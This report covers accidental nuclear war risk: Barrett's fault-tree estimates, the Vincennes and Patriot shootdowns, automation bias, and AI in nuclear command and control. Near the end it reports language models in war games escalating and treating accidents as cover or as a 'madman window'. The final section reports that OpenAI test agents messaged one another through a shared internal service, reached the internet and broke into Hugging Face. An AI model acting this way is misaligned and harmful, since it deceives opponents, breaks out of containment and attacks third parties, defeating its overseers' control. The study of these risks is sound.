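Barrett and colleagues used records of small failures to estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a disaster could happen. Where any one of several events would be enough, they added their rates. Where several things had to go wrong together, they multiplied the rate of the first by the probabilities of the rest.

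For example, suppose there are two serious false alarms a year, one in 50 reaches the president as an apparent attack, and he would launch in one in 100 such cases. The expected rate is 2 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.0004 launches a year, or one every 2,500 years. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way in the real model.

In the model, if officers take *y* minutes on average to resolve a false alarm and have *w* minutes before they must decide, the chance that they are still unsure at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). If they need two minutes on average and have ten, that chance is about 0.7%. If they have only four, it is about 13.5%. Losing six minutes makes an unresolved alarm about twenty times as likely, even though the sensors and the officers are as good as before.

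The model bases its number of false alarms on American figures from 1977 to 1983. There were between 43 and 255 missile display conferences on possible threats each year. There were no threat assessment conferences in four of the seven years and two in each of the others. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russian systems behaved similarly. They took one crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis every 50 years as the most likely rate, and assumed that each would last between 13 and 30 days. Many of these figures are uncertain, so they ran the model 10,000 times with different values.

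| Assumption | Average yearly chance | Median | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are wide, with the highest figure in the top row 350 times the lowest. Even the lowest, about one in 5,000 a year, is hard to dismiss. Borrie remarks that most people would not board an airliner with a one-in-10,000 chance of crashing.

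The model is weakest at its last step, in which a leader decides whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues know of only one case in which false signs of attack led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. They estimated the chance of a launch by first assuming that every probability from 0 to 100% was equally likely, then updating on the cases that had ended safely. With one safe case, this gives an average chance of one in three. Few people would think Boris Yeltsin was that close to firing, and the high figure mostly reflects how little evidence there is.

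If there were fewer false alarms than Barrett and colleagues assumed, the model's estimate is based on fewer alarms that ended safely, so the estimated danger of each alarm is higher. This partly offsets the reduction in estimated risk from having fewer alarms.

Other parts of the model may make the risk look too low. It leaves out many ways a war could start by mistake, and it treats most of its uncertain quantities as unrelated, though in a real crisis they could all get worse together. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to any single figure.

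Barrett and colleagues checked their results against the absence of war between 1975 and 2012, but those 37 years could only rule out a yearly chance above about 8%. At 2% a year, the chance of getting through them without a war would still have been 47%. They also compared their median with an estimate of about 1% a year by the engineer Martin Hellman. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Hellman was estimating the chance of nuclear war from all causes and they had borrowed his figures for how often crises occur.

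*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's later paper for the American research organisation RAND, still warned that one country might mistake an exercise, the weather or a malfunction for an attack. Newer data would help, but NORAD has not published its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

The model is more useful for comparing risks than for measuring them. On its assumptions, the two countries would average about half a day a year in a severe crisis over the long run, but crises account for about half of the average risk in the top row of the table. An hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. This result depends heavily on the assumption that leaders in a crisis would accept a warning from one kind of sensor, as Blair's account of NORAD suggests they might.

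Barrett and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which would give leaders more time to check a warning. In the top-row case, the median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.5% a year if one country moved its submarines, and to 0.3% if both did. These figures could all be far too high or too low, but the comparison would still hold if the error affected them equally. The harder practical problem is that each country would need a way to confirm that the other's submarines had moved, and a country that trusted the arrangement too much could be more vulnerable to a surprise attack from close to its shores.

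## Automated air defences that shot down the wrong aircraft

Every nuclear near miss ended before anyone fired, but crews of conventional air defences have fired by mistake. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner they mistook for a fighter, and in 2003 American Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British jet and an American one. Computers helped these crews judge whether they were under attack. Investigators could compare some of the crews' accounts with recorded data, which historians of the nuclear near misses can rarely do.

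### Iran Air Flight 655

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that can track many aircraft at once. On 3 July 1988 the ship was near the Strait of Hormuz, where the US Navy was protecting tankers during the Iran–Iraq War. Its crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Iraq had mistakenly attacked another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. At 10:13 that morning *Vincennes* opened fire on Iranian gunboats.

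Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai four minutes later. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony, which conflict on what the aircraft was doing.

Aircraft carry a transponder that answers radio queries with a code, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner sent only a Mode III code, which both civil and military aircraft use. But about three minutes after take-off, a member of the ship's crew who was querying it on a separate device reported a Mode II code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced an F-14, and a colleague labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain. He had set the device to the distance of Bandar Abbas, and the setting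 did not follow the airliner as it flew towards the ship. Investigators thought the code might have come from a military aircraft still on the ground.

| | Aegis recordings | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Mode III only | Mode II, matching an F-14 |
| 20 nautical miles from the ship | About 10,000 feet, climbing | Descending, according to several |
| 15 nautical miles | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 11,000 feet according to one, 7,700 according to another |
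| When the ship fired | 12,950 feet, climbing, at 385 knots | About 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |

Some of the crew who recalled a descent may have been remembering the wreck as it fell, since the aircraft next passed through 7,800 feet only after the missiles had hit it. But the captain also received false reports of a descent before he fired. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, whose own readout would have shown a steady climb. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects information that doesn't fit. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, so he used every gap on the crowded internal circuit to warn his colleagues, and was yelling towards the end.

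The captain's air-defence adviser passed these reports on without looking at the readout on the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Captain Rogers was mostly watching the gunboats. He had planned to shoot at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. When an officer jumped up and suggested the aircraft might be an airliner, Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. Nobody answered the ship's radio warnings. He decided to fire less than four minutes after first learning of the aircraft, and two missiles killed all 290 people aboard.

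### Did the false altitude matter?

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted it. Crowe argued that an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still approaching the ship without answering, and that it could have attacked from its true altitude.

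Crowe had a point, because an altitude does not identify an aircraft. But he was defending the Navy's decision, and he had been wrong about the facts before. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he first told the public the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, whereas Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor.

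The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless because of its course, the lack of radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and past experience. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as an airliner. The information available that morning could therefore lead to the right answer, but *Sides* was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not flying towards it.

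The design of Aegis also contributed. Its large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so officers had to find the numbers on a smaller readout. Crowe recommended displaying whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The screens also showed the "F-14" label alongside radar data, although the label was only a crew member's conclusion. An officer who checked the screens to confirm what his colleagues were telling him would therefore have seen the same mistake.

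### The Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army used its Patriot surface-to-air missiles against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot crews had no orders to attack aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how several failures combined:

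1. The Patriot computer identified missiles partly from their flight path. Its definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world instead of only those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado fitted it.
2. The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted IFF query, known as Mode 4. Its transponder had probably lost power in a way that gave the crew no warning.
3. The battery could not use the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft had, because nobody had loaded the codes.
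4. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.
5. A symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

Both airmen died. The inquiry describes the battery as "operating autonomously", by which it means working without its usual links to headquarters. The crew, not the computer, decided to fire, so the system had a human in the loop, meaning that the weapon could not engage a target until a person authorised it.

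If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile. Mode 1 might not have saved the Tornado either, because if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, both IFF checks would have failed together, another common-mode failure.

In April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, named in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the supposed ballistic missile. The board's full report is secret, and its public summary doesn't describe what the crew saw or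 how long they had. Fox News reported a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the pilot bombed the Patriot's radar in response.

Overall, the board judged the Patriot a "substantial success" against missiles. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. But the board found three weaknesses behind the attacks on friendly forces:

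- Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.
- Air-defence systems shared little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone".
- The Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not a war in which friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

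Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the 30 days the board studied. If the software had misclassified one mission in 4,500 as a missile, it would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones. Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,000 missions. That rate looks excellent, but the record looks alarming when measured against the eleven targets in the board's account, two of which were friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

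### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) warns that it is particularly dangerous in a crisis, when people are under stress and have little time or clear information. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes users "surrendering their judgment to the system". It also notes that rule-based systems often perform poorly in new situations. The Patriot's broad definition of a missile was such a rule, and it worked badly when many friendly aircraft were flying nearby.

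It is less clear that the crew who shot down the Tornado showed automation bias. They had hardly any other evidence to check the computer's classification against, and they did as the Army had trained them. The people who chose the classification rules and wrote the training had much more time to consider what would happen if the computer was wrong. According to the British inquiry, the training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

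The crew of *Vincennes* made nearly the opposite mistake. A system with a human operator can go wrong in three ways: the machine gives a wrong reading, the operator trusts a wrong reading, or the operator rejects a correct one. The first two occurred together in the Tornado case, while *Vincennes* is mainly an example of the third:

| | People act on the machine's reading | People act against it |
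|---|---|---|
| The reading is correct | Patriot crews fire at Iraqi missiles, 2003 | *Vincennes* crew report a descent, 1988 |
| The reading is wrong | Patriot crew fire at the Tornado, 2003 | Stanislav Petrov reports a false alarm, 1983 |

"Rejects" is a little strong for *Vincennes*, since the coordinator may never have taken in the numbers on his readout, and the captain's adviser didn't look at his own. The adviser trusted his colleagues much as the Patriot crew trusted their computer, and nobody in either case made an independent check.

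The remedies for these mistakes can conflict. Teaching operators to doubt the computer might have saved the Tornado, but it would also encourage them to overrule correct readings. In an invented example, a system classifies 1,000 aircraft and gets 50 wrong. An operator corrects 40 of those errors but also overrules 5% of the 950 correct readings, which adds about 48 new errors. The total is then about 58, slightly worse than the system's original 50. If he overrules only 1% of the correct readings, the total falls to about 20.

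The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for a person to improve on it, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct readings to overrule by mistake. If the machine makes one error in 1,000 readings, an operator who catches 80% of errors makes the results worse by wrongly overruling just one of the other 999. This count also gives every error equal weight, although failing to fire at a real missile and firing at an airliner have very different consequences.

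The *Vincennes* case is weak evidence that keeping people in control makes a weapon safe, but it also doesn't show that Aegis should have decided alone. Aegis could measure the airliner's height and speed but not identify what type of aircraft it was. If programmers had set it to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached from a military airfield and ignored warnings, it might have shot down Flight 655 even with accurate data.

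### New systems, rushed crews and tension

Crowe called *Vincennes* "one of our first experiences" with Aegis in battle. The radar worked very well, and the problem was how people used the equipment under pressure, so the case offers little support for the idea that new equipment is dangerous because it breaks down. The ship had deployed with five days' notice and missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed. This is only weak evidence that haste was to blame, because the Navy had given the ship its highest readiness ratings and the crew had trained in the Philippines on the way.

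A change in crew positions probably mattered more. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, so a less experienced officer took over that man's usual post. Crist concluded that this removed a second check on the operators' reports. The lack of that check mattered most in an emergency, as did the lack of a control centre at Malmstrom during the Cuban crisis.

Haste contributed more clearly to the Tornado case, since the Army had put the battery into operation before its communications equipment arrived. Such mistakes also happen with familiar equipment. Decades after *Vincennes*, another American cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the mistake.

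Tension made an attack seem likely to the crew of *Vincennes* before they had examined the evidence. Their recent experience supported this expectation. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But crews had mostly challenged aircraft they already found suspicious. One regional air traffic centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July, so an aircraft picked at random was much more likely to be civilian than one that a ship had challenged. By treating Flight 655 as a suspect from the start, the crew wrongly grouped it with the mostly military aircraft that ships had challenged.

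### How much carries over to nuclear weapons

We can't use the rate of mistaken shootdowns to estimate the chance of a mistaken nuclear launch. The US Department of Defense report explains that commanders in the Gulf did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first, and a captain who hesitated could lose his ship. A president whose submarines would survive an attack has more reason to wait. Shanahan says that a decision to use nuclear weapons is supposed to follow a long process involving many systems, although launch on warning could shorten it to minutes.

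A longer chain of approval is safer only if the people in it have independent information. Rogers asked for approval, and the admiral in charge of the regional task force agreed that he could fire if he warned the aircraft first. But the admiral's staff had no time to verify the ship's report of an F-14, so his approval was based on the same mistake. By contrast, the officers who rejected the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had their own sensor data.

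The *Vincennes* crew more closely resembles the Cold War crews who already had the means to fire. Like them, Captain Savitsky of B-59 reportedly mistook an aircraft's actions for an attack. The shootdown of Flight 655 makes it more plausible that a trained crew in that position could have fired.

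## AI in nuclear warning and launch decisions

The crews of *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries had only minutes to judge whether they were under attack, and they relied on computers to do it. The people who run nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders to the forces, could face the same problem with far more destructive weapons. NC3 already relied on computers during the Cold War, but those followed fixed rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) now mostly means programs that learn from examples, and even their designers often can't explain a particular result. Such programs could enter NC3 at five points:

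| Task | What AI could do | What a mistake could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Pick out missile launches in satellite and radar data | A false alarm or a missed attack |
| Fusing data | Combine sensor readings and intelligence into one picture | A false alarm that seems to have several sources |
| Advising | Assess the enemy's intentions and draft options for leaders | An order to fire, based on bad advice |
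| Transmitting orders | Route messages and defend the network against hackers | A lost, garbled or forged order |
| Launching | Fire when certain conditions are met | A launch that nobody ordered |

If AI only senses, combines data or advises, a person still gives the launch order, so a false alarm could lead to inadvertent use. A launch by a machine on a false alarm, without a human order, is accidental use.

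Governments disclose little about what AI they have adopted. In 2026 Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, who write about AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued on protecting NC3 from cyberattacks, but the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

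Bruce Blair said that during the Cold War NORAD gave intelligence analysis as much weight as a satellite or radar. If it still does, a program that only summarises intelligence could supply half the case for believing that an attack is under way, although nobody thinks of the program as part of the warning system.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The closest precedent for an automated launch is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union deployed in case an American first strike killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked:

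1. Someone switched the system on.
2. Sensors watched for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system tested its communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too. It transferred the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

People therefore controlled the first step and the final decision. Perimeter also required an actual explosion, so none of the Cold War's false alarms could have triggered it alone. It may have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, because Soviet leaders could expect retaliation even if they waited and were killed.

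Its weakness was that one event could meet both conditions. A nuclear explosion near Moscow might also have cut the link to the leadership, and the sensors could not have shown whether the bomb was American or a Soviet one detonated by accident. The official in the bunker would then have been the only safeguard left, and he might have had no contact with anyone who knew what had happened.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States may need an AI-based automated system of its own because hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave less time to respond. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) reply that the Soviet Perimeter system followed fixed rules, whereas people might not understand how a machine-learning system reached its decisions. Fixed rules can be bad, but engineers can read them and look for cases where they would fail.

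### The argument from Petrov

Opponents of AI in nuclear decisions often cite Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet false alarm of 1983. The usual argument has three steps:

1. Petrov doubted the alarm for reasons that were not in his instructions.
2. A machine in his place would have followed the instructions.
3. Replacing people like him with machines would therefore make a mistaken launch more likely.

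Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that Soviet doctrine called for immediate retaliation, and that Petrov reached the right decision by "using instinct more than formal protocol".

The first step is only partly right. Petrov's belief that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles came from his general knowledge, and he had learned to distrust the satellites partly by working on their software. But comparing the satellites with the ground radars was a normal check, and officers were in the bunker to assess the satellites' reports.

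The second step holds for the actual computer in the satellite system, which counted five launches and reported them. A slightly better program could have included Petrov's main reason as a rule, such as "treat any attack by fewer than ten missiles as doubtful". Like Petrov's reasoning, that rule would have cast doubt on a real but small first strike. The main difficulty is that a programmer has to think of the rule before the alarm, whereas Petrov could think of it during one.

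Newer programs weaken the second step further. A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and replies in text, can draw on knowledge that nobody gave it for the task. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a small sample of such models' advice to nuclear-armed states. A quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A language model might therefore have come up with Petrov's reason, though not necessarily every time. Brookings concedes that a very good AI system might have shown restraint, perhaps more than some people would.

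Even if the first two steps were true, the third would not follow. The third step depends on how officers and machines perform across all false alarms, and we remember Petrov because he was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers wrongly confirm one false alarm in 50 and a machine wrongly confirms one in 500. Over 1,000 false alarms, the officers would make 20 mistakes and the machine two. The machine would be much safer overall, even if one of its two mistakes was an alarm that Petrov would have recognized as false. People can also introduce errors, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

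That comparison leaves out how mistakes spread. Officers differ, so a colleague or superior may catch what one of them misses, whereas copies of one program are likely to make the same mistake when they receive the same data. A machine that replaced only Petrov would have left his superiors to assess the warning, but one that also replaced them would have removed several chances to catch an error. Petrov's case is therefore a good reason to keep people who have the time and information to question an alarm, but weak evidence that a person would usually judge alarms better than a program.

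### Would AI catch false alarms sooner?

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, because a program can process far more data than people can under time pressure. Some Cold War cases support this argument. Software that tracked the sun and the satellite's viewing angle could have warned Petrov that reflections were likely. On 3 June 1980, a program that compared the command posts' displays could have flagged the mismatch within seconds.

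Speed matters because officers have to resolve an alarm before a deadline. Suppose they have ten minutes and need four on average. If AI cut that average to two minutes, the chance of an unresolved alarm in Barrett and colleagues' model would fall from about 8% to 0.7%.

The Cold War examples benefit from hindsight, since it's easy to design a check for a fault that engineers have already found. Even such a check can fail, as NORAD's program for catching the June 1980 fault did.

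A deeper objection is that warning centres have no data from a real nuclear attack with which to train the program, only records of missile tests, space launches and false alarms. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right about every alarm so far, but it could never detect a real attack. Designers therefore have to add simulated attacks, and the program learns to recognise what they imagine an attack would look like. It might miss a real attack that looked different. It might also be fooled by a realistic simulation on the live system, like the one that appeared on American screens in November 1979.

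The lack of data matters less for some tasks than for others. Missile tests provide plenty of examples of what a launch looks like, so a program could learn to tell a rocket motor from sunlight on a cloud. It is much harder to learn whether a launch is the start of a war. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 really was a large rocket, and Russian officers had to work out what it was for. People lack experience of nuclear attacks too, so the shortage of data doesn't show that they would do better than a program. But without that data nobody can test how often the program would recognise a real attack, and a commander should distrust any precise figure for this.

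Schwartz and Horowitz cite the Soviet RYaN programme as an example of biased data, because Soviet officials fed its computer mainly information that confirmed their fears. The computer model was still unfinished during Able Archer, but the example shows how a program can return its designers' assumptions to them as analysis.

### When one model reads two sensors

Data fusion can also weaken the protection against false alarms that a second, independent sensor gives. In the earlier example of an officer judging an alarm, each sensor gave a false alarm in one of every 1,000 hours, so two independent sensors would both give one in the same hour only once in a million hours.

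Now suppose that one AI model interprets the data from both sensors. Most false alarms still come from the individual sensors, but one in ten comes from a fault in the model that makes it read both sets of data as an attack. This happens in 1/10 × 1/1,000 of hours, or one in 10,000. The two alarms are then about a hundred times as likely to be false together, although neither sensor gives more false alarms than before. Using the same chances of attack as in the earlier example, the results are as follows:

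| | Independent sensors | Both read by one model |
|---|---|---|
| How often both give a false alarm | Once in 1,000,000 hours | About once in 10,000 hours |
| Chance that a double alarm is real, quiet times | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that a double alarm is real, severe crisis | 99.99% | 99% |

In quiet times, an officer who thought the two alarms were independent would put the chance of an attack at 50% when it was really 1%. In a crisis, both figures would be close to 100%, but one double alarm in 100 would be false, while the officer would expect only one in 10,000 to be.

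A system that gave officers only an AI model's combined assessment would withhold the kind of direct sensor data that showed that the November 1979 attack warning was false. Adding a second model might help, but if both were trained on the same simulated attacks, they could make the same mistakes.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers know most about how AI might advise leaders, because they can test language models' decisions in war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early example by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, used models as the leaders of invented countries. According to Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

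*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Every turn, each player assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

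| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The best-known result is that 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear use, meaning smaller weapons used against military targets. That figure is probably too high, because Payne counted every action at or above the level of tactical use, including some, such as a "final nuclear warning", that were only threats. He also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which is how his university reported it in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026). The models did use nuclear weapons in the games, but the published totals don't show exactly how often.

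The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and won outright if it gained enough. Payne found it alarming that no model chose any of the eight available concessions. But a model that made concessions would normally have lost territory, so this result may reflect the scoring more than the models.

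Another rule simulated accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. This rule caused two of the three all-out wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme actions. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games and objects that they only ever escalated the conflict. Payne reports that accidents caused the two wars but still counts both in GPT-5.2's total.

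When a model had an accident in these games, its opponent did not know that it was one. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its own accident had created a "'madman' window", because its opponent might now think it would escalate unpredictably. Claude treated an accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear signal. A government whose missile had launched by accident would urgently need to convince its enemy that the launch was a mistake, so an adviser that looked for ways to exploit the mistake could be very dangerous.

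Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a real warning of attack always comes with a deadline, and the model had looked safe in tests without one.

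Jensen and colleagues used a different method and found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In crises, every model selected nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same crisis question all agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation came from the test design, because the researchers used a setting that makes answers vary and shuffled the options each time. But a president who received one of those answers wouldn't know what the other four would have been. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint either, because Gemini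 was the most consistent model in crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the goals in a game may explain much of the escalation. At Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they ran a war game in which AI players could write their own moves. When the players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they can't say which difference mattered. Others attribute escalation to the models' training texts, which contain much about coercion and nuclear strategy.

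We can't use any of these results to estimate how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. No population is at risk in a game, and people also tend to act more boldly in war games than they would in reality. Jensen and colleagues had no human experts' answers to compare with the models' answers. Running a game thousands of times would measure a model's behaviour in that game more precisely, but it would not show whether the game resembles a crisis. Games are better at exposing weaknesses, such as advice that changes when someone repeats the question or adds a deadline.

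These experiments also provide little evidence about Petrov's job. The players in Payne's game saw what their opponents had done, so they never had to decide whether an attack was real. Jensen and colleagues did not include an option to ask for more information, although that is often the best response to a doubtful alarm.

### Why a state might automate its threats

Schwartz and Horowitz think the risk of automated launch could itself make it attractive to governments. A threat to attack another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such a contest to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. A leader who handed the launch decision to a computer would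 be doing something similar, because the prospect of retaliation would not stop the computer unless it was programmed to take that into account.

To test this idea, Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read a vague Russian warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the invading forces. They then read an explicit threat to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In one version President Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Each member of the public read one version, while members of Parliament (MPs) read both. Compared with Putin's threat, the automated threat had these effects:

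| | First public sample (800 people) | Second public sample (about 1,060) | MPs (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO ignored the threat | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| People were less willing to ignore the threat | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support ignoring the threat when it was automated, even though they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought an automated threat would be an easier excuse for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

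The effect on MPs was small. On a seven-point scale, making the vague threat explicit reduced their willingness to ignore it by 0.39 points, and automating the threat reduced that willingness by a further 0.18. A government could therefore get most of the benefit by making the threat explicit without automating it. The result also comes from only 117 people answering questions about an imaginary war.

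Respondents in the experiment were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which made the automated threat easier to believe than it would be in practice. A real government would be unlikely to show an enemy its computer code and would have a good reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz answer that an enemy might back down even if it only suspected the system was real. They still oppose automated launch, but think it could tempt a state that was losing a war or feared an attack on its leaders.

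In the scenario, the system would launch if Russia's early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, so a false alarm could start a nuclear attack even if NATO had done what Russia demanded. The public saw more danger of such an accident when a computer was in control, but the MPs put the risk at 28%, barely above the 26% they gave when Putin would decide. The danger could even help the country making the threat, since fear of an accident might persuade NATO to stay out. A government that adopted this system would be deliberately accepting a greater risk of accident to frighten its enemy.

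## Deploying an AI system by accident

When a bomb falls out of an aircraft, everybody can see that it has left the place where it was supposed to be. Software has no bomb bay or silo, and an AI system may run for months in a laboratory or an office before it affects anything outside. Accidental deployment of such a system means that it acts on the real world when its makers or owners did not mean it to. This can happen in three ways:

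- A test reaches live systems, because testers leave a connection open or the system finds one.
- Staff carry out the output of a tool that was only meant to advise them, without really reviewing it.
- An update changes the behaviour of a system that is already in use.

Somebody has approved the system in each case, but only for a test, only to give advice, or only as it behaved before the update.

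### Tests that reached live systems

Two AI companies disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. None of these incidents involved a weapon.

The larger one began at OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they left messages for one another on a shared internal service, reached the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

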